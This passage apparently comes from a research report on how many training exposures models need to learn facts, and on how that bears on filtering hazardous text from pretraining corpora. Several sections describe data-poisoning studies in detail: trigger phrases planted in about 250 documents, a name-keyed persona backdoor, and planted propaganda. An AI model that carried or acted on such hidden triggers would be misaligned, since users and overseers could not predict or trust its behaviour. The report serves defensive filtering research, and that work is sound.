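The required count also depends on whether the test measures recognition or recall. Multiple-choice questions test only recognition. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) describes models that can pick out the answer when a question reverses a fact they have learned, but cannot generate it. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning cut a model's score on open-ended trivia questions from 63.1% to 43.8%, with little change in multiple-choice accuracy. The facts were still in the model, but a test of recall alone would have missed many of them.

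A model that fails to recall a fact may need examples of how to retrieve facts rather than more exposure to that fact. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model saw certain facts only as plain statements and got none right when asked for them in a list format. The researchers then wrote some of the other facts as requests, leaving the tested facts as statements. Accuracy on the tested facts rose to 12% when 1% of the facts were written as requests, and to 74% when 20% were. Harmless questions and answers elsewhere in training could similarly teach a model how to retrieve hazardous facts.

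Using a fact is harder still. Chang and colleagues found that each exposure helped least with sentences the model could complete only by combining several statements. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared repeating one statement with training on varied examples of the same fact. After repetition, models scored 26 to 28 percentage points lower under strict marking than under lenient marking. When questions required applying a fact or combining it with others, their answers were often roughly right but not exact. Training on varied examples improved strict scores on these questions, even though it included no worked examples of applying a fact.

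### Why planted facts need fewer exposures than real ones

Gaber and colleagues' small models were close to their best after about 1,000 exposures, but BLOOM, which is nearly 500 times larger, answered little more than half of the trivia questions whose facts had 10,000 relevant documents. Gaber and colleagues suggest that the corpus counts are too high. The overcount that Kandpal and colleagues measured would account for a factor of about three.

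The rest of the gap probably comes from the planted texts and the tests. A planted document is about 20 tokens long and contains almost nothing but the fact. Its subject has a unique name, so the model can't confuse it with anything else. The test is multiple choice, with four options, whereas BLOOM had to produce the answer itself.

The planted facts also appeared much closer together than facts in material that slips past a filter would. If a fact appears once every 25 billion tokens, the gaps between appearances are about a thousand times longer than for a fact that appears 300 times in 7.2 billion tokens. These experiments therefore probably understate how many exposures a model would need to learn the same fact from the scattered material a filter misses, though the larger models that developers deploy would need fewer.

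## Why a model with limited capacity may ignore rare facts

The studies of real corpora and planted facts mostly show accuracy rising gradually with exposure. There is also a theoretical argument for a threshold, a frequency below which a model will not learn a fact however long it trains. A model can store only a limited amount of information, and training tends to use that capacity where it improves predictions most. Storing a rare fact improves them very little. If this holds for hazardous facts, a filter only has to remove enough documents to push each fact below the threshold.

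### How much a model can store

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured stored knowledge in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They trained models on made-up biographies with each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender. Every birth city came from a list of 200, so identifying one takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. The six attributes together take 47.6 bits per person.

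They calculated how many of these bits a model had stored from its total loss on only the words that carry the facts, such as the name of the city. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits. A model with no information about someone's birth city gives the right one a probability of 1/200, for a loss of 7.6 bits. If training raises that probability to 1/2, the loss falls to 1 bit, so the model has stored the other 6.6. They summed the stored bits over everyone in the dataset, added some for information about which names occur in it, and divided by the number of parameters.

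After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This was true of models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, almost regardless of their depth and width. After 100 exposures, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, got a similar figure with a different method. They looked for the smallest model that could learn a set of random facts perfectly, allowing up to 40,000 exposures per fact. For sets of 1,560 facts or more, that model stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter. But in their largest test, 99% of the parameters were in the table that stores a vector for each token, which had to grow because every new name was a new token. The rest of the network needed only 4,617 parameters for 49,920 facts.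 They argue that earlier estimates partly reflect short training and limited tuning, so 2 bits per parameter may not be a fixed limit.

At that rate, a model with 10 billion parameters could store the attributes of about 420 million people, so the facts in a few thousand missed documents would easily fit. The theory is about whether storing them is the best use of the model's capacity.

Allen-Zhu and Li showed that other training text competes with useful facts for a model's limited capacity. They made seven-eighths of the training tokens "junk", drawn from biographies of 100 million other people, most of which the model never saw. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored as little as a twentieth of what it had stored without the junk. Even with 1,000 exposures, it stored less than it had after 100 exposures without junk. When the junk instead repeated biographies of the same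 1,000 people, it did not reduce how much the model stored.

Putting a special token at the start of every useful biography reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one. The token apparently helped the model learn which text was worth storing. If a developer labels each training document with its website, the label might similarly help the model store hazardous facts from a site the developer failed to filter out.

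### How training allocates capacity

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) presents a theory of this competition. It treats a fully trained model as one with the lowest average loss possible for its capacity. A share *r* of the training data, called the mixing ratio, comes from a dataset full of facts, and the rest is web text. Minimizing the loss is then like packing a knapsack, with capacity going first to whatever reduces the loss most per bit.

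Suppose a fact comes up once in every 100 million tokens. Storing one bit of it lowers the loss by one bit each time it comes up, so the average loss falls by a hundred-millionth of a bit per token. Suppose also that using the same capacity for web text would lower the average loss by a billionth of a bit per token. Storing the fact then lowers the loss ten times as much, so the best possible model stores it. If the fact came up only once in every 10 billion tokens, storing it would lower the loss a tenth as much as using the capacity for web text, and the best possible model would leave it out.

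Training for longer on the same mixture doesn't change either value. Chang and colleagues proposed a learnability threshold that has a similar effect, but it comes from forgetting rather than limited capacity.

The value of spending capacity on web text depends on the size of the model, because a larger model has already captured the most useful patterns. Gu and colleagues assume, in line with earlier studies, that the loss on web text follows a power law in capacity *M*:

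*L*(*M*) = *C* + *A* × *M*^−*α*

Here *C* is the loss that no model can remove, *A* is a constant, and *α* measures how quickly the loss falls as capacity grows. The gain from one more unit of capacity is the slope of this curve with its sign reversed:

−*L*′(*M*) = *α* × *A* × *M*^−(*α*+1)

A fact is worth storing if its frequency in the training data, *f*, is greater than this gain. (Strictly, one should multiply the gain by 1 − *r*, the share of web text in the mixture, but this is close to 1 when the facts are a small part of the data.) The threshold frequency is therefore proportional to the gain:

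*f*_threshold ∝ 1 / *M*^(*α*+1)

Capacity is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so *M* can stand for either. The formula doesn't include the amount of information in the fact, because a 20-bit fact takes up twice as much capacity as a 10-bit fact but also reduces the loss by twice as much each time it comes up.

If all the facts in a dataset are equally frequent, they cross the threshold together. As models get larger, they should go from learning none of the facts to learning all of them over a narrow range of sizes, no wider than the capacity needed to store the dataset.

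### The biography experiments

Gu and colleagues tested this with models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using the design of the open Pythia family. They trained the models on mixtures of educational web pages and invented biographies with five attributes each. They counted an answer as correct only if the model produced the exact attribute.

They first trained 70-million-parameter models on 32 billion tokens, using 320,000 biographies. At mixing ratios up to 0.2, accuracy was 0.4%, no better than guessing. It was 0.8% at a ratio of 0.25, 7% at 0.3, 40% at 0.4 and 58% at 0.45. Learning begins at a clear threshold, but accuracy then climbs steadily rather than jumping to its maximum. The loss on biographies shows a similar break, so the strict scoring doesn't cause the threshold.

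They then trained the model with a ratio of 0.2 for sixteen times as long. By the end, each biography had appeared in training about 3,000 times, and the model's accuracy was still near zero. The model had enough capacity, since the biographies contain about 15 million bits and a model of this size can hold roughly 140 million. With a ratio of 0.8, the same design reached 87% accuracy after about 400 exposures per biography.

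The runs with 410 million parameters show more precisely where the break occurs. Some of them used a random subset of the 1.28 million biographies. Each biography is about 100 tokens long, so we can work out how often the model saw it. The accuracies below cover only the biographies included in training, and the accuracies for the subsets are approximate.

| Biographies | Mixing ratio | Interval between exposures | Exposures | Accuracy |
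|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million | 0.2 | 640 million tokens | 50 | 0.4% |
| 1.28 million | 0.3 | 430 million tokens | 75 | 0.5% |
| 800,000 | 0.2 | 400 million tokens | 80 | 2% |
| 720,000 | 0.2 | 360 million tokens | 90 | 70% |
| 640,000 | 0.2 | 320 million tokens | 100 | 75% |
| 1.28 million | 0.4 | 320 million tokens | 100 | 80% |
| 320,000 | 0.2 | 160 million tokens | 200 | 93% |

Accuracy rises from 2% to 70% when the interval between appearances of each biography shrinks from 400 million to 360 million tokens. The two runs with an interval of 320 million tokens have similar accuracy despite their different mixing ratios, so accuracy depends on how often each biography appears.

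The number of exposures also rises down the table, but this doesn't seem to explain the result. When Gu and colleagues trained on the first mixture for four times as long, giving 200 exposures per biography, accuracy stayed near zero. With 100 exposures that were twice as frequent, accuracy had reached 75% to 80%.

Gaber and colleagues planted facts in models of about the same size at frequencies far above this threshold, so their results are consistent with it.

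Gu and colleagues also found breaks in models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and for a simple procedure, calculating the slope of a line. However, they trained the two largest models on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens, much less than the full training the theory assumes.

### How the threshold changes with model size

To test the formula, they divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies. For each model size, they went from the most common group to the rarest and took the threshold to be the frequency of the first group on which accuracy fell below 80%. This threshold fell in inverse proportion to *M* to the power 1.152. They separately measured how the loss on web text falls with model size and got an *α* of 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283.

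The two exponents are fairly close. But a gradual learning curve would also cross 80% at some point, and that point would also move as models grew. The experiment is therefore better evidence for how the threshold changes with model size than for a sharp break.

A model ten times larger has a threshold about 14 times lower (10^1.152) with the measured exponent, or about 19 times lower (10^1.283) with the predicted one. Suppose a filter with 98% recall leaves a fact exactly at some model's threshold, and each missed document contributes equally to the fact's frequency. For the fact to stay at the threshold of a model ten times larger trained on the same mix of text, the filter's miss rate would have to fall from 2% to between 0.10% and 0.14%, a recall of about 99.9%.

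In the earlier example, a fact appears once every 25 billion tokens after filtering. If the threshold for a 410-million-parameter model is one exposure every 380 million tokens, the formula also implies that a model needs roughly 11 billion to 16 billion parameters to learn this fact.

That estimate is very uncertain. The 70-million-parameter model began to learn when exposures came every 107 million to 128 million tokens. The larger model, with nearly six times as many parameters, could learn from exposures about three times as far apart, while the formula predicts eight to ten times as far apart. The larger model might have learned rarer facts with more training. But if the roughly threefold increase is real, a model would need more than 100 billion parameters to learn the fact in the example.

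Gu and colleagues also looked for the pattern in finished models, using the 14,000 questions of PopQA. They couldn't count how often each fact appeared in the training data, so they used the monthly page views of the relevant Wikipedia articles. For each model, they estimated how popular a subject had to be for accuracy to stay above 60%. In the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, this threshold generally fell as a power of model size, though at different rates. The trend also held across 30 models from these families and Llama-3.

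The relationship is loose, though. Using it in reverse to estimate the unpublished size of GPT-4o mini gave 24 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 5 billion to 118 billion.

### Why partial filtering does not backfire

At a mixing ratio of 0.2, a 410-million-parameter model trained on all 1.28 million biographies learned almost nothing, while one trained on a random 56% of them learned most of that subset. If filtering hazardous documents had the same effect, a model could learn more when half of them were removed than when none were.

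Results improved because Gu and colleagues kept the mixing ratio fixed. Biographies still made up a fifth of the training data, so with fewer of them, each appeared more often. Keeping half the biographies doubled the frequency of each, which raised it above the threshold.

A filter doesn't normally do this. In the earlier example, the filter removes 98 million tokens from a corpus of 500 billion, so a fact that appears only in the remaining documents becomes 0.02% more frequent. Even if the filter also removed a tenth of the corpus by mistake and the developer didn't replace it, the increase would be about 11%. Facts that also appeared in the removed documents become rarer.

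Removing some facts also frees the capacity the model would have used for them, but too little to matter. Even if each of the 100,000 target documents contained 1,000 bits of new information, storing all of it would take only 0.5% of the capacity of a 10-billion-parameter model.

Partial filtering could make the remaining facts more frequent if the developer reserves a fixed share of training for one source. Suppose scientific papers must supply 5% of the tokens and the filter removes a fifth of the papers. The developer would have to repeat each remaining paper, including any hazardous ones the filter missed, 1.25 times as often to fill the quota. The developer could avoid this by keeping the number of repetitions of each paper fixed.

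How often a fact appears in training also depends on how compactly the text states it. Gu and colleagues added short entries, each containing only a name, birth date and occupation, to a dataset of real Wikipedia biographies, while keeping the mixing ratio at 0.1. When the short entries amounted to 10% of the original text, each fact appeared about twice as often and the model learned four times as many facts. At 30%, each fact appeared about three times as often and the model learned 20 times as many. A missed table or list of questions and answers could therefore matter more than its length suggests.

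### From uniform biographies to real text

The proof assumes that the model is fully trained, that the facts are equally frequent and unrelated to one another, and that web text contains no information about them. The last assumption is doubtful for hazardous biology, which has a lot in common with ordinary biology. If the same knowledge helps a model predict both kinds of text, both add to its value, and the model may learn it even when the hazardous text alone is below the threshold. The formula applies better to details that appear only in the target material.

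In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on web text mixed with small invented tasks. Only the larger models learned the rarest tasks, which supports the idea that small models use their capacity for what is common. But when the researchers kept the overall frequency the same and inserted the examples in bunches, models learned less if the bunches were further apart. This differs from the theory, in which only a fact's overall frequency matters.

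Huang and colleagues explain this by interference. In a small model, training on common text overwrites what the model learned from the last batch of rare examples. A larger model can learn the common text well enough that further training on it changes the model little, so more of what it learned from the rare examples survives until the next batch of them. If they are right, limited capacity makes forgetting worse, so the two are not separate obstacles. They say that this is not a complete account of scaling, and they did not test larger models or unusually long training runs.

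Gu and colleagues expect the break to be less visible in real data, where facts vary in difficulty and may have different thresholds, but they think it still applies to each fact. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) similarly describes each model as memorizing only the facts that are more common than some cut-off frequency. Across 93 open-weight models, accuracy on a set of mostly obscure questions rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Among models of the same size, newer ones were not significantly more accurate, which suggests that newer training methods have done little to help models store rare facts.

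In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked models to list academic references on 24 topics and found that quality rose smoothly with model size and with the number of papers on the topic. As with the corpus counts, this smooth average leaves open whether individual facts have thresholds. Many answers were partly right, naming a real paper but getting the year or a co-author wrong, which gives some reason to doubt such thresholds. Models can know some details of a paper but not others, though each detail could still have its own threshold.

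Their results also suggest that increasing model size extends knowledge to rarer facts more slowly than the threshold formula predicts. The median paper that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had 2,419 citations at 8 billion parameters and 806 at 405 billion, a threefold drop for a fiftyfold increase in size. The formula predicts a drop of 90 to 150 times. The comparison is rough because citations are an imperfect guide to how often a paper appears in training data, and a model asked for ten references will probably list well-known papers before the most obscure ones it knows.

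## Whether the number of examples or their share of the corpus matters

According to the capacity theory, a model learns a fact only if the fact takes up a large enough share of the training text. Studies of data poisoning, in which someone plants text to change a model's behaviour, seem to contradict this. They find that a fixed number of planted documents is enough, regardless of how much other text the corpus contains.

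The difference matters for filtering because training corpora keep growing. In the earlier example, a filter with a 2% miss rate leaves 2,000 target documents, or 20,000 if the corpus is ten times as large with the same mix of text. The larger corpus is as safe as the smaller one if the share matters, but if the count matters, the developer has to cut the miss rate to 0.2% to get the same protection. The answer also determines whether adding clean text, which lowers the share but not the count, makes the missed documents less harmful.

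The number of examples and their share of the corpus are hard to separate because developers usually train larger models on more text. A common rule for using computing power efficiently is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model ten times larger gets ten times as much text. An experiment that follows this rule changes model size and corpus size together, and their effects may cancel out.

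### Planted text in small and large corpora

*Hubble* pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Each model had two versions, one trained on ordinary web text and one on the same text with book passages, biographies, chats and test questions planted in it, most of them between 1 and 256 times. The researchers also removed 7,540 web documents that matched the planted text, so that the counts would be accurate. The planted text made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

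A passage planted 64 times in both corpora makes up one-fifth as large a share of the larger one. On nearly all the tests, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized planted text less well when it trained on the larger corpus. The count is therefore not all that matters, and the researchers recommend diluting sensitive text by training on more data.

Dilution did not prevent memorization, though. The researchers checked whether the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens had a lower loss on planted passages from little-read books than on similar passages it had never seen. For passages planted once, this was true in 54% of random pairings, where chance would give 50%. The figure rose to 56% for passages planted 4 times, 73% for 16 times and 99.6% for 64 times. Sixty-four copies of a passage total roughly 15,000 tokens, or 0.03 per million tokens of the corpus. But a lower loss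 is a very sensitive sign of memorization. In one comparison, it was detectable at 4 copies, while the model only began to recite the text at 16.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) separately studied the effects of growing the model along with the corpus and of growing only the corpus. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text that included up to 3,162 copies of a test of 5,000 mathematics problems with solutions. At 20 training tokens per parameter, 100 copies made up about 21% of the smallest model's training text and 2% of the largest model's. For any given number of copies, the larger models still benefited more, so the tenfold increase in model size more than offset the tenfold drop in share.

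They then kept the model's size fixed and trained on up to 16 times as much text, adding only new text. This raised the loss on the test problems for models that had seen many copies of the test. So for the same kind of model, either the count or the share can seem to matter, depending on whether the model grows along with its corpus.

These models had memorized solutions rather than learned mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the models solved almost none of them, however many copies they had been trained on. The results are therefore better evidence about memorizing text than about acquiring a skill.

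A fixed number of copies also has less effect if a lot of clean text follows. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, continued the pretraining of models with 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens, the first 2 billion of which included five copies of some mathematics and programming test questions. The models' scores on those tests rose at first, but by the end of training the gain could be close to zero.

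### Hidden triggers

The strongest evidence that the number of examples matters, rather than their share of the corpus, comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, running each combination of settings three times. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 documents, planted at random positions, that taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

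At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Although the share fell about 22-fold between these two models, the effect did not clearly change.

Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. This varied the amount of clean text fourfold without changing the size of the model, and the planted documents still worked about equally well. That makes it less likely that the dilution was offset by larger models needing less exposure, as in the mathematics experiment.

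Two further experiments gave similar results. Souly and colleagues continued the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of planted examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the model learned the behaviour after seeing a similar number of them each time. In fine-tuning, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to how many planted examples the model needed.

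Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German-switching behaviour, and the researchers leave open whether more complex behaviours need more examples. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when the planted documents are as sparse as the fact in the filtering example, which appears every 25 billion tokens. Even for the largest model, a planted document appeared about every billion tokens.

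### Unsafe images

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment on text-to-image models to separate the effects of the number of unsafe examples and their share of the training data. They started with 7.94 million images, of which a classifier had labelled 96,000 as unsafe for reasons such as nudity, violence or weapons. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on this collection and on six variations of it. Each model then generated 10,000 images, 90% of them from prompts chosen to elicit unsafe content, and the researchers used the classifier to count the unsafe ones.

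| Training images | Unsafe training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |
| 8.2 million | 412,000, including repeats | 5% | 25.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 8.6 million | 829,000, including repeats | 9.6% | 26.4% |

With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6% of outputs were unsafe after training on the large collection and 26.2% after training on the collection of 1 million. With the share of unsafe images held at 1.2%, cutting their number from 96,000 to 12,100 made no statistically significant difference. Cutting the number to 1,200 made the outputs less safe, which the researchers attribute to the lack of variety in such a small collection.

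However, the table counts each image in the collection once, and a model can train on the same image many times. Every model trained for 100,000 steps on 256 images at a time, or 25.6 million images in all, counting repeats. That is about 3 passes through the collection of 8 million images and about 26 through the collection of 1 million. The 96,000 unsafe images therefore produced roughly 310,000 exposures in the large collection and 2.5 million in the small one. When the length of training is fixed, a higher share always means more exposures, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their main conclusion to a fixed training budget.

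To separate the effect of share from that of exposure, they trained another model with an unsafe share of 0.6% for twice as long. This doubled its exposures from about 155,000 to 310,000, but its rate of unsafe outputs rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. The model with a 1.2% share had also had about 310,000 exposures by the end of its normal training, and it was slightly less safe: 20.0% of its outputs were unsafe on the same prompts, and 19.7% in a repeat run.

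That result supports the view that the share matters rather than the number, but the difference is little more than one percentage point and the researchers ran the longer training only once. The rate of unsafe outputs also falls during training for other reasons. With no unsafe training images, it fell from 33.5% after 25,000 steps to 15.6% after 100,000. Any further decline of this kind could have hidden a small effect of the extra exposures.

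Model size made little difference. A model three times as large produced unsafe outputs 16.3% of the time when none of its training images were unsafe and 19.7% when 1.2% were, compared with 16.6% and 20.6% for the smaller model.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports similar evidence for language models. Researchers planted online discussion that favoured one of two named entities. In a model with 65 million parameters, preference for that entity rose by 18.6 percentage points when planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens, by 9.5 points at 0.01% and by 3.0 points at 0.001%. At a fixed share, the effect was roughly the same in larger models, up to 1.3 billion parameters. But larger models lost more of it in later fine-tuning. The two largest kept less than 15% of the shift, while the smallest kept about 40%.

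### When facts depend on the count

For facts, whether the number of examples or their share of the corpus matters seems to depend on how far the facts are above the threshold. If a fixed number of exposures were always enough, halving a fact's share of the text would double the training needed to learn it. Gu and colleagues tested this by measuring how long 70-million-parameter models took to learn invented biographies that made up different shares of the training text.

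When the biographies made up more than 40% of the training text, the amount of training needed rose linearly with the reciprocal of their share, as expected if the number of examples mattered. At lower shares it rose much faster, perhaps exponentially. At a share of 25%, reaching 40% accuracy took more than 2.9 times as long as a power law fitted to the higher shares predicted.

Learning therefore appears to depend on the number of examples for facts well above the threshold, but on their share of the corpus for facts near it. Hazardous facts are rare in filtered corpora, so the results near the threshold are probably the better guide to them.

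### How a threshold frequency becomes a threshold count

A threshold based on share can still look like a constant count when models and corpora grow together. In the capacity theory, the threshold frequency is proportional to *M*^−(*α*+1), where *M* is the size of the model. The number of times a fact at the threshold appears in training is this frequency multiplied by the number of training tokens, *D*:

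*n*_threshold = *f*_threshold × *D*

If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the size of the model, *D* can be replaced by *M*:

*n*_threshold ∝ *M*^−(*α*+1) × *M* = *M*^−*α*

This last step is an inference from the formula of Gu and colleagues, in which *α* is about 0.15 using their measured exponent and 0.28 using their predicted one. If models are trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a model ten times larger has a threshold frequency 14 to 19 times lower, but a threshold count only 1.4 to 1.9 times lower. Someone comparing such models could easily mistake the threshold count for a constant.

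If the developer trains the same model on more text, the threshold frequency stays the same and the threshold count rises in proportion to the amount of text. A model trained on 500 billion tokens would need five times as many copies of a fact as one trained on 100 billion. *Hubble* found an effect in the same direction. The formula is also consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues' findings that larger models gained more from each copy and that extra text alone diluted the effect.

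A threshold count from one experiment may therefore not apply to a model with a different ratio of text to parameters. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. By the formula, its threshold count would be more than 90 times that of a model of the same size trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The higher threshold offers no protection if the extra text contains target material at the same rate, because the number of exposures would rise by the same factor.

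### Why triggers are different

The formula can account for the main result of Souly and colleagues. It predicts that the threshold count falls by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4 as models grow from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers tested only 100, 250 and 500 documents, so the number needed could have fallen from nearly 250 to just over 100 without their noticing.

But the formula can't account for the models trained on half and double the usual amount of text. Since 100 documents were too few with half the text, it implies that at least 400 would be needed with double, but 250 were enough. The trigger does not seem to compete with other text for capacity the way a biography does.

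One likely reason is that ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so training on clean documents does little to undo what the model has learned to produce after it. The behaviour also takes little capacity to store. "Produce gibberish after this phrase" is a simple rule that helps the model predict a long stretch of text each time it applies, whereas storing someone's birthplace helps with only a word or two. Under the capacity theory, the rule would therefore have a much lower threshold than a biographical fact, perhaps too low for this experiment to detect.

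Adding clean text can even strengthen a triggered behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and got one that was no longer in use. Alone, these examples had little effect on how the model answered other questions. The researchers then added 20,000 examples in which users with other names got modern bird names, which reduced the old names from 100% of the training examples to 3%. The model now adopted a 19th-century persona in 72% of its answers to general questions from Michael, up from 8%, and rarely did so for anyone else.

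Their explanation is that the original examples didn't show whether the old-fashioned answers went with birds or with Michael, and the clean examples made this clear. The number of examples still mattered, since in a second model, reducing the 600 examples to 100 while keeping the total the same cut the rate from 77% to 8%. The contrast mattered too. In a related experiment, Clarke and colleagues found that adding unrelated instructions weakened the effect.

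Hazardous facts are unlikely to be this isolated. A technical term in a missed document probably also appears in ordinary scientific writing, so training on clean text keeps changing what the model predicts around that term. This could overwrite the hazardous fact, or help the model learn it by teaching the surrounding science. Either way, the 250 documents in the trigger experiment are a poor estimate of how many it takes to teach a hazardous fact.

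### Why output tendencies follow the share

The image results concern what a model tends to produce when a prompt allows many outputs. Friedrich and colleagues argue that training fits the model to the mix of images in its training data, so adding safe images makes it less likely to produce an unsafe one, even if the number of unsafe images stays the same.

The effect on outputs grows more slowly than the share of the training data, however. Increasing the unsafe share eightfold, from 1.2% to 9.6%, made the excess over the model with no unsafe images about two and a half times as large, from 4.0 to 9.8 percentage points. In the propaganda experiment, a hundredfold increase in share made the effect about six times larger.

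A request for a specific hazardous fact is different because no more common answer will satisfy it, so the model has to know the fact. Filtering can make a model less likely to produce something while leaving it able to, so measuring how often the model produces it can't show whether the ability remains. The experiments with planted facts are therefore a better guide to hazardous knowledge than those with unsafe images or triggers.

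### The miss rate a larger corpus requires

Suppose again that a filter with a 2% miss rate leaves a fact exactly at a model's threshold. The table shows the highest miss rate that would keep the fact at or below the threshold after the developer makes the corpus ten times larger.

| Change | If only the share matters | If only the count matters | By the capacity formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same mix of text | 2% | 0.2% | 2% |
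| Same model, no new target documents | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| Model ten times larger, same mix of text | 2% | 0.2% | 0.10% to 0.14% |

For a fixed model, the capacity formula gives the same answers as a rule based on share. When the model grows along with the corpus, the formula is slightly stricter than a rule based on count. A developer who trains a larger model on a larger corpus therefore can't assume that the earlier model's miss rate is still low enough, even if target material makes up the same share of the text.

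How much the filter must improve is much less certain. The formula comes from experiments on small models, and Smith and colleagues' results on academic references suggest that the threshold falls more slowly. At the rate they found among Llama models, a model ten times larger would need a miss rate of about 1% rather than 0.1%.

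## Exposure needed for visual styles, languages and procedures

Exposures to a fact are fairly easy to count, because a document either states a person's birthplace or doesn't. Hazardous capabilities also involve skills, which models learn from many different examples. Exposures to a skill are harder to count because each example shows only part of it, such as one painting in Van Gogh's style or one sentence of French. There is less evidence about skills than about facts, and it comes from harmless abilities such as imitating painters, labelling the nouns in a foreign sentence and calculating the slope of a line.

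### How many images it takes to imitate an artist

In *How Many Images Does It Take?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) estimated the "imitation threshold", the number of images of a person, or by an artist, that a text-to-image model has to train on before it can produce a recognizable imitation. Measuring it directly for one artist would mean training a series of models that differ only in how many of that artist's works they see. They estimate this would cost $10 million for an artist with 100,000 images. Instead, they compared many artists within a single trained model. An artist with 300 images in the training data shows roughly what would have happened if a more famous one had also had only 300.

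They collected four sets of 400 names: celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists. For each name, they searched the captions in the training data, then used an image classifier to discard pictures that didn't show the person or the artist's work. On average, only 60% of the images whose captions mentioned a name showed the person or their work. They had the model generate 1,000 images per name and scored how closely these resembled the most similar training images. They then ordered the scores from the name with the fewest training images to the name with the most, and ran an algorithm that finds where the average of a sequence shifts. They took the first shift as the threshold.

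| Model | Images in dataset | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | 400 million | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 2.3 billion | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.3 billion | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.85 billion | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

The thresholds range from 208 to 626 images. An earlier version of the study, *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024), covered only the Stable Diffusion models and gave the range as 200 to 600. These are counts of images in the dataset, so the number of exposures is higher if the model trains on each image more than once.

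The published margins of error, 1 to 5 images, make the thresholds look more precise than they are. Verma and colleagues recalculated each threshold on 1,000 random subsets of the names, and the margins appear to be the spread of the results divided by the square root of 1,000. The spread is a better guide to the uncertainty, and for Stable Diffusion 1.1 it was 85 images for celebrities and 26 for modern artists.

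### Whether the imitation threshold is a real break

This comparison assumes that artists with the same number of images are equally easy to imitate, that nothing else linked to image count affects the score, and that every image of an artist teaches the model about the same amount. Verma and colleagues tested these assumptions and concluded that they hold, but some of the tests are weak. For example, they averaged the differences in score between names with nearly equal counts and got almost zero. Some of these averages are negative, so positive and negative differences must have partly cancelled out, and individual names could still differ a lot.

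To check whether images contribute equally, they further trained a model on 20 random selections of 400 images of the same politician, and the scores varied little. But selections this large would average out most differences between images, and the study's outliers suggest that images do differ. One celebrity appears in 706 training images but is alone in only six of them, and the model imitates her poorly. Politicians have about twice as many solo pictures as celebrities, which may be why their thresholds are lower.

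The automatic scores match human judgement. Fifteen people rated generated images of 40 celebrities, half above the threshold and half below. Their ratings correlated with the scores at 0.85, and in 82.5% of cases they agreed with the threshold about whether the model could imitate the celebrity. A single expert rated 20 art styles and agreed with the threshold in 95% of cases. These results support the scoring more than the exact threshold. Many of the names have counts far above or below the threshold, so a somewhat different one might have agreed just as well.

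The best check is an experiment that controls the number of images. Verma and colleagues had estimated a threshold of 234 images for Stable Diffusion 1.4. They fine-tuned the model on pictures of ten politicians who had become well known only after its release, mixed with 10,000 random images. The politicians' average score was 0.07 with 50 images each, 0.16 with 100, 0.21 with 200, 0.26 with 250, 0.29 with 400 and 0.34 with 800. Politicians above the original threshold had averaged 0.26, so the researchers set the threshold in this experiment at 250 images, about 7% more than the estimate.

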